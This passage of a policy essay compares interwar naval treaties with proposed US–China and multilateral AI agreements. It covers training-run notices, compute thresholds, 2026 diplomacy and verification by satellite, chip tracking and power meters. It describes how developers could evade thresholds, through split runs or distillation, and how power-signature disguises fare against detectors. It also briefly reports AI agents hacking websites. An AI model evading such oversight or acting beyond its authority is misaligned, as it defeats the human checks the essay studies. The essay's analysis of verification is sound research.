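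The American proposal had a different purpose from the naval notices. The Department of Commerce relied on a law about industrial support for national defence. It wanted to know whether American companies were producing enough advanced models for the defence industry, and whether it should stimulate more development. The rule would have given rival governments little reason to feel reassured.

### The 1936 system applied to training runs

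The 1936 naval treaty provides a fairly complete template for a notice between governments. The table applies that template to AI, with the main problem with each item in the right-hand column.

| Rule for warships in 1936 | Possible rule for training runs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A programme for the year, sent in its first four months | Each government lists the runs above the threshold that it, or developers under its jurisdiction, plan for the year | Governments have to collect the plans from companies first |
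| Fifteen particulars of each ship before work starts | Developer, sites, number and type of chips, planned operations, starting date and expected length | Companies regard much of this as a trade secret |
| No keel until four months after notice | No run until an agreed number of days after notice | The wait may be longer than the run |
| A new notice and a new wait after an important change of design | The same if the planned operations rise by, say, 30 per cent | Developers often change a run after it has started |
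| Four months' notice before alterations that move a completed ship into another category | Notice before further training takes an existing model over the threshold | Someone has to keep a running total for each model |
| Final details within a month of completion | Operations actually used, and the date the run ended | Developers may keep training a model after they release it |
| A list of ships already under construction when the treaty takes effect | A list of runs already under way | Few, if the number of developers is small |
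| Confidential until the government that supplied the information publishes it | The same | Domestic secrecy laws may forbid sharing |

The list of particulars would be the easiest part to write. The 1936 list left out armour, and a list for AI could similarly give the size of a training run but leave out the data and methods. A rival would learn roughly how ambitious the run was without learning how to copy it.

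The yearly programme would be less reliable for training runs than it was for ships. In Britain and the United States, the legislature had to vote money for the warships on the list, but a government could list a training run without funding it. A cautious government could list ten runs when it expected two, so that it would never have to wait for the next year's programme, and its rivals would have to guess which ones were real. The 1936 treaty partly addressed this problem by requiring each government to state every year which ships from its earlier programmes it still meant to start. An AI agreement could also require governments to report cancelled runs, which would at least expose a government that regularly listed far more than it carried out.

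Most large warships belonged to the government that reported them, and the 1936 treaty contained little about civilian ships beyond a peacetime ban on preparing merchant vessels for guns, other than by strengthening their decks. Companies own most large AI models, so a notice about training runs would cover mainly civilian projects, and governments would need domestic laws like the EU's to obtain the figures.

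Those laws would also have to let governments share what companies report. The Commission must keep that information confidential. The American proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which bars the government from disclosing such information unless the president finds that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". A president would have had to find that keeping the figures secret from China harmed American defence before passing them to China under that law. Congress could write a different rule, but it would be openly authorising officials to give American companies' plans to a rival.

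The waiting period would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the 2026 order that reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump withdrew the draft after reportedly raising concerns that it would hold American companies back against China, and the signed version allows 30 days. That wait was voluntary and applied only to American companies. A mutual wait would answer part of the objection, because Chinese developers would have to wait too.

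A waiting period would also make it harder for one side to race in response to the other's notice. If both governments accept a wait of 120 days and one gives notice on 1 January, its run can start on 1 May. If the other gives notice the next day, its own run can't start until 2 May, so it can't get ahead. Developers need not leave chips idle during the wait, since EU law already assumes that they plan large runs well in advance.

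### Published proposals

Researchers have looked to nuclear arms control for a model more often than to the naval treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of an agreement under which certain high-risk training runs would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. This goes further than notice, because the auditor could refuse. The size of a run could be one test of whether it was high-risk.

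Baker also considers declarations, in which governments report what they have and where it is. Under nuclear treaties, states declare all the nuclear material on their territory. An AI agreement might require them to disclose where their data centres are. Baker thinks states could accept this, because nearly all have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. He concedes that governments have so far been less worried about AI, and so less willing to pay for such a system.

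He recommends starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, as happened with the strictest nuclear agreements. The naval powers strengthened their notification rules in much the same way between 1922 and 1936. But Japan left the talks before the strongest naval rules were ready, so a gradual approach works only if the important parties stay long enough.

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control is more likely to work if its rules are clear, governments can comply and check one another's compliance, and only a few countries have to agree. They do not propose advance notice of large training runs, but these conditions can be used to judge it. Notice of very large runs does well on the last condition. The Department of Commerce estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

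Lamberth and Scharre also warn that rules are harder to keep when a party can break them by accident. Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, but this restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit London by mistake in August 1940. A developer that underestimated a training run's compute could likewise cross a threshold by accident. The EU permits an error of 30 per cent, so a run reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could in fact use 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the threshold for notice well below the level of compute that concerned them.

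The 1936 treaty dealt with a similar boundary between battleships and cruisers by leaving a wide gap between their permitted sizes. New cruisers could not normally exceed 8,000 tons, and new battleships of the ordinary type could not be smaller than 17,500 tons, so no one was likely to mistake one for the other. Governments seem very unlikely to forbid medium-sized training runs to create a similar gap.

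### Runs that are hard to count

The proposed American rule treated machines as one cluster only if very fast connections joined them, so a company could have trained one model across several smaller data centres that each fell below the cluster threshold. The Commerce Department would still have received notice, because the rule also counted the run as a whole and applied to American companies' foreign branches.

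Governments could miss a large run if each counted only the computation done on its own territory. If a company did 6 × 10²⁵ operations in one country and 6 × 10²⁵ in another, neither government would see a run above 10²⁶, although the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The 1936 treaty avoided the equivalent problem by requiring each government to report ships built for it abroad as well as at home. Rules for AI notices could require the developer's home government to report the total and the host governments to report their shares. Splitting the model instead of the run should not let a developer avoid giving notice either. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that trains parts of a model separately and then merges their weights has to add up the computation used for all of them.

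Developers often improve a model after its main training run by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the main run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes another 5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶, but neither stage is above 10²⁶. The American proposal counted reinforcement learning as training, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and a company might have argued that these were two runs.

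The EU avoids this argument by counting all the computation that goes into a model and requiring companies to keep tracking the total after the main run. The count includes discarded work, so a developer that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. The same principle would suit a system of notice between governments, which could require a report before further training took the total over the threshold.

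The EU's method has a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines do not count the computation that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small copy, and the copy would fall below the EU threshold. The large model would normally need its own notice, but the EU's rules concern models meant for the market, so one that never left the company might not need one. A treaty would have to cover every large run, whatever the developer planned to do with the resulting model.

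Small differences in wording have defeated arms control before. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the pre-1914 ban on poison gas, which covered only gas released from projectiles. Germany used canisters in its first large chlorine attack of the First World War, so the ban's wording did not cover the attack.

The AI Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security. An advance-notice agreement between rival states would have to cover secret government projects of this kind, because rivals would fear them most. The government running such a project would have to report it.

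Baker's nuclear history suggests that notices alone would be a poor defence against a government determined to hide something. The early nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. But in every case, other states discovered the programme or the government abandoned it before it produced a weapon.

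A duty to give notice would still make it harder to refuse to discuss a hidden training run once it was discovered. In 1938 Japan could refuse to discuss its giant battleships because no treaty bound it. If it had signed a list that left them out, proof that they existed would also have shown that Japan had lied. Whether anyone could obtain such proof about a training run is a separate problem.

### How a compute threshold ages

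A ton of battleship meant much the same in 1936 as in 1922, but the performance that AI developers can get from a given number of operations rises as they find more efficient methods.

Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a constant factor every year. A level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would then take 10²⁶ divided by that factor after one year, by its square after two, and so on. Published estimates of the factor vary widely, so the table shows the result for three assumed values.

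| Years later | Half as much each year | A third as much each year | A tenth as much each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At the middle rate, a developer could train an equally capable model below the American threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after a little more than two years. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would fall within three years to 10²³ operations, the amount the Commission considers typical for training a model with only a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

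Yet European governments have mostly complained that the threshold is too low. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

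The two complaints come from different aims. A government that wants notice of every model able to do a particular dangerous thing should lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants notice only of the most advanced models should raise it as developers use more computation. The AI Act is closer to the second aim, because it addresses capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Rival governments would probably want both kinds of notice, which a single threshold cannot provide for long.

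The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and the Department of Commerce expected to update its own. Changing a treaty threshold would require every party's agreement, unless the treaty contained a timetable, which could easily be wrong. If governments agreed to divide the threshold by three each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the correct rate was a halving each year, that threshold would be more than three times too low, and governments would receive many unnecessary notices. At the fastest rate in the table, it would be 37 times too high and would miss many of the models they cared about.

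Frequent meetings would therefore be safer than a fixed formula. The Washington treaty's eight-year wait for a conference on technical change would be far too long for AI. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall more than 6,500-fold in eight years.

A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it, as navies did when they built cruisers as close as they could to the 10,000-ton limit.

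Executive Order 14409 avoids these problems by testing what a model can do. But a government can run such a test only after at least some of the training is finished, which is too late to trigger advance notice. Developers can forecast test results from smaller runs, and the EU's guidelines let them submit such forecasts when they dispute a model's classification. A treaty could use computation to decide which runs need notice and include a forecast among the particulars, but a government would have less reason to trust a rival's forecast than a count of the rival's chips.

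### Weeks of training and years of building

The US Navy laid the keel of the battleship North Carolina in October 1937 and commissioned the ship in April 1941, 1,260 days later. With the full four months' notice before keel-laying, other governments would have known of the ship about 1,380 days before it entered service, and the waiting period would have accounted for less than a tenth of that time.

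A training run can be much shorter. The smallest cluster covered by the proposed American rule could carry out at most 10²⁰ operations a second. At half that speed, the rate the Commission assumes in one of its examples, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Larger runs on the same machines would take proportionally longer, but a cluster ten times as powerful would complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days.

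If governments had a month to report a run after it started, as they did for ships under the London treaty of 1930, the notice could arrive after the run had ended. If a 23-day run could not start until 120 days after notice, the wait would provide about five-sixths of the warning before the run ended.

That warning would be most useful to a rival government whose developers already owned enough chips to match the run within weeks of starting their own. Four months' notice would be of little use to a government without those chips, because it could not build and equip a large data centre in that time. Earlier reports about computing clusters would help such a government more. The American proposal asked for these too, and the order behind it also required the location and total computing power of each cluster.

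A computing cluster is more like a shipyard than a ship, since its owner can use it to train many models or to serve customers. A rival that knows a cluster's size can work out how much training is possible, but not how much is planned. A notice system would therefore need reports on clusters, to give early warning of capacity, and on training runs, to show how developers meant to use it.

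## AI summits and US–China talks compared with the naval conferences

Governments would have to negotiate any system of advance notice for training runs. Since 2023 they have discussed AI at international summits and in separate talks between the United States and China. By early December 2026, neither the summits nor the talks had produced a binding duty to report anything.

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

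| Summit | Who signed | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, Britain and China | To build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced models | An international panel of scientists published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
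| Seoul, leaders' session, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU formed a network of institutes in November 2024 |
| Seoul, ministers' session, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain; China attended but did not sign | To work on proposals, before the next summit, for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe | The Paris statement contained no thresholds |
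| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the United States and Britain declined | To make AI open, inclusive and environmentally sustainable | The statement left follow-up to later international meetings |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 |

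Over successive summits, the agenda moved away from the dangers of AI. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Seoul texts put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, the Paris summit gave more attention to investment and energy use, and the New Delhi summit concentrated on what AI could do for economic development. The British government refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because, it said, the text did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the Paris summit.

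The United States, Britain and China all signed the main text at only two summits, the first at Bletchley Park and the latest. Neither text included commitments as specific as the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. Even at Bletchley Park, only a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with companies on testing new models before release.

The scientific reports are the clearest case of a promise that governments kept, but they summarise research on AI risks and do not require any government to disclose its own plans. Sixteen companies made a more specific promise in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Some met the deadline and others missed it.

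### From Geneva in 2024 to Washington in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office.

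Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Economic officials met in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but this overlooks the earlier Geneva meeting.

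At the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate accounts. The American one, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses the term AI and says the next round is expected in November. Neither account defines an incident or says how soon a government would have to report one.

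The day after the visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and chief American negotiator, set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The Bletchley group had worked on such testing without China. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the institutionalist case for exchanging information.

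Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's own department and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they talked for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication about AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, or give a date for another round.

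It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times had expected the leaders' meeting to be that exchange. If it was, the two governments met the deadline. But the leaders covered many subjects in an hour, which left little time to compare methods of testing AI models. In his reported remarks afterwards, Bessent did not describe such a comparison or say that the incident channel had opened.

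Bessent announced an understanding about military AI on American television on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes. The second is much narrower, and says only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a commander approved an operation and an AI system then chose 500 targets, the operation would satisfy the second version but probably not the first.

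The American government-funded broadcaster VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's public remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said but does not mention armed forces.

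In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but back in Washington on 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by the Arizona radio station KJZZ.

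The two countries' armed forces were also in talks, and in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the memorandum was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Trump and Xi expected to meet again later that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

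### Five differences from the naval conferences

| | Naval conferences, 1921–36 | AI summits | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Three to five naval powers | From 28 countries to nearly 90 signatories | Two |
| Treaty to revise | Yes, after 1922 | No | No |
| Next meeting | Partly fixed by treaty | Depends on a country offering to host | One exchange promised by November 2026; otherwise tied to leaders' meetings |
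| Preparation | Poor before Geneva, good before London in 1930 | The host drafts a statement | Economic officials met shortly before the September summit |
| Power to bind | Ratified treaties | Voluntary statements | Separate official accounts and spoken remarks |

The US–China talks resemble the naval conferences more closely than the AI summits do in the number of parties. The five powers at Washington owned the fleets that mattered to one another, and most companies that train the largest AI models are American or Chinese. Most of the countries that signed the New Delhi declaration have no such companies, so their signatures add legitimacy but do little to restrain AI development. A bilateral agreement would still leave out developers elsewhere, as the London limits of 1930 left out the French and Italian fleets.

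The naval powers already had a treaty when the Geneva conference of 1927 collapsed, so the limits on battleships and the ban on building new ones stayed in force. If the US–China dialogue collapsed, there would be no earlier agreement to fall back on. The next negotiators would also have to start with definitions, which the naval powers had largely settled in 1922.

The naval treaty also made it harder to let talks lapse quietly. When Japan gave notice that it was terminating the treaty, all the parties had to confer within a year. Nothing comparable happened when the US–China talks of 2024 stopped. The AI summits have been more frequent than the naval powers' meetings, but they depend on invitations and can end if no government wants to host.

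**Preparation** is harder to judge, because the governments have published little about it. Britain and the United States settled most of their cruiser dispute in private before the London conference of 1930. The New York talks of September 2026 also came before the leaders' meeting, but the officials seem to have agreed on what to discuss, not on terms. KJZZ reports that Trump's cabinet is divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling American chips to China and Bessent more hawkish. Coolidge did not settle similar disagreements among his delegates, and this contributed to the failure at Geneva.

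The greatest difference is that the naval treaties were binding. The naval powers signed and ratified one text, so each knew what it had accepted and could point to the clause that another had broken. In 2026 an American official described a Chinese promise about military AI, but the Chinese government has not published it and could deny having made it if a Chinese commander let an AI system start an operation. The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", whereas the 1922 treaty outlasted every government that had signed it.

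On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and its commitments fall on companies. It contains no promise from the American government to China and no commitments by Chinese developers, so it is closer to an understanding between a navy and its own shipyards than to a treaty between naval powers.

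### The case for talking without signing

For some American analysts, the lack of binding terms is an advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this argument shortly before the Beijing summit. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes regular contact but warns that talks can drift into limits that only the honest side obeys. It gives two historical examples:

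- **Open exit.** Japan left the Washington treaty system and built what it liked, while the other powers had spent years designing their navies around the limits.
- **Secret cheating.** The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

R Street argues that AI combines both dangers, because outsiders cannot tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it, and AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage. It recommends crisis channels and discussion of shared concerns, on the model of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and wants negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs".

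The naval example supports this less well than R Street suggests. The other treaty powers had two years' warning of Japan's exit, and they raised their limit on battleships eighteen months after the exit took effect. The treaty was also not to blame for the lack of American ships that it allowed but Congress did not fund. Poor verification, which R Street names as a cause of both failures, did not cause Japan's departure.

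The warning about open exit is, however, more serious for AI than it was for battleships. Training is so much faster than shipbuilding that a rival that had limited itself might fall behind before it could respond. R Street is also right that AI has no good equivalent of tonnage, since even a compute threshold goes out of date.

The hotline is a weaker model for talks without commitments, because the two countries that set it up also accepted limits on nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

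R Street also criticises the choice of negotiators, objecting that China sent diplomats instead of engineers to the talks under Biden and that the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety. Experts would have to define an AI incident, but the Geneva and London naval conferences suggest that they should take part in the negotiations without leading them.

### The case for binding terms

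Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which military decisions humans must make. Without such limits, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. A general statement that humans should be involved does not prevent this, because a commander who approves every recommendation within seconds is still involved. Liao conceded that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants governments to work these out first.

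Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. If only American law required this, it would be the one-sided restraint that R Street fears. Only a reciprocal agreement could answer that objection, and the United States and China have not begun to negotiate one.

A government can accept a binding duty without limiting what it builds. The 1936 naval treaty set no ceiling on the number of ships but bound its parties to announce them. The United States and China could likewise agree on what counts as an AI incident, how many hours each has to report one, and when their officials must meet again. None of these terms would slow American companies. R Street's second warning would still apply, because an honest government would report its embarrassing accidents while a dishonest one stayed silent.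 But if a government has promised to report accidents and hides one, its rival may find out. Under the arrangements of September 2026, neither government has published a rule that requires it to report accidents.

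## Whether rival AI states could believe each other's restraint

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, or just to announce them in advance, each government would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. In the 1920s, navies could count one another's battleships without entering a dockyard. Outsiders can similarly find large AI data centres, but they can't see what the chips inside are doing.

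### What outsiders can see

AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside, alongside rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The research organisation Epoch AI looks for this combination in satellite images and compares what it finds with building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts estimate a site's power from the type, size and number of its cooling units. They expect about 80 per cent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

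Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. A satellite image from June 2025 showed coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which indicated that the fans were turning and the first building was probably in use. Anyone watching had about twenty months' warning. By August 2026 the site's chips had an estimated combined peak speed equal to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Working together at half that speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. But an observer could not tell from the fans whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

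Public information about the world's AI computing capacity is incomplete, though intelligence agencies may know more. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of that capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Only three of the 86 sites in the database in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies build.

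Sales records show who bought most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They think further research could trace all but about a million. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show how they are used, though, because many companies rent them out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers or report something similar.

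Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and the time each site would need to perform 10²⁶ operations at half its peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 4 months |
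| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 32 years |

Satellites can therefore find most sites large enough to complete such a run within a few months. But if better methods cut the computation needed to train a dangerous model to a tenth, a site that looked like a supermarket could train one in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

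None of these observations reveals a model's weights, the methods that produced it or what it can do. A rival government can test a company's model only if the company has released it.

Intentions are also hard to judge. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems.

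### Methods of checking an agreement

Governments would need to check that each declared use of AI chips was what its operator claimed, and that there were no large undeclared uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways of doing this, three relying on equipment and three on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most methods still need years of research, but that inspectors could do some of the same work if governments let them in.

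The table combines the two assessments with more recent work on network taps and power meters.

| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Could begin at once | Governments must admit foreigners to data centres |
| Security features in the chips | A record of what each chip did | Needs research; some basic features exist | A government may distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
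| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Early designs | Cannot reveal undeclared sites |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site's activity fits its declaration | Tests on simulated data | Need secure installation and further analysis |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | Whether it produces the claimed result | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Access to code and data could expose secrets |
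| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost any violation | Among the readiest | Depend on how many people know and whether they stay loyal |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or false declarations | Already possible | Other governments may not be able to check the findings |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap at the edge of a computing cluster to record its traffic for later checking. The paper explicitly leaves out undeclared computers, so a government that used the tap would still need another way to find them.

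Some of the most specific results concern power meters. During training, chips typically alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so a site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. Five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

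They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one sometimes defeated the detector, which still caught at least 87 per cent of runs using that disguise over a full day. Small-scale training tests suggested that the disguise would also at least roughly double the computation needed, and might almost quadruple it.

All the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Even an accurate meter would show only that a site was training something. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent per site per day, so a system that watched 100 sites would produce a false alarm about every ten days. Governments would need a routine way to discuss these alarms before treating them as violations.

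### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

The same readings could also reveal more than whether a site was training, because the rhythm varies with the size of the model, the hardware and how the operator divides the work among chips. A rival that stored the readings might later use them to learn about a developer's methods.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, extends Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Daley describes the trade-off as the signal and the secret travelling together. A computing cluster may serve commercial customers, research and military projects at once, so an inspector who came to check a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its shortages are.

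Daley also expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. AI can make monitoring more accurate, but it can also extract more secrets from the data that monitoring collects.

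Nuclear negotiators had a similar dispute in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face similar questions, such as how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect.

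Daley's answer is "filterability", which means designing the system to pass on evidence of compliance and as little else as possible. For example, a sealed power meter could report only that it had detected training, without transmitting the detailed readings. The inspected government could also check what the device had sent. Daley considers it unproven that such a system could withstand another state's attempt to extract more.

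The trade-off is weakest for finding a large data centre, which takes little or no access. It is strongest for checking rules about what a model can do or how a developer trains it, which takes more access. A modest agreement to report large clusters could be easier to check than a limit on training, but it would give less reassurance.

### The argument in The Manhattan Trap

Governments might accept more exposure if they feared the alternative enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about superintelligence, an AI system that would vastly exceed human ability at nearly every mental task. They start from the assumptions of people who favour a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, they argue, a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or concentrate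 so much power at home that democracy ends. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint and would probably risk revealing some sensitive information to get it.

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

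Fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a state from building superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If monitoring lowered the second estimate below 10 per cent, it would hold back instead.

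The argument is persuasive if one accepts its assumptions, but governments may not. Neither Xi's call for human control of AI nor Trump's refusal to slow its development shows that his government considers a race more dangerous than letting a rival monitor its data centres.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and suggest keeping its training clusters apart from military ones. Daley's description of mixed-use clusters fits current development better, since companies own most of the chips and outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site. Governments could require separate sites, but they would first have to agree that the danger justified the expense.

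### The 2026 pauses as signals

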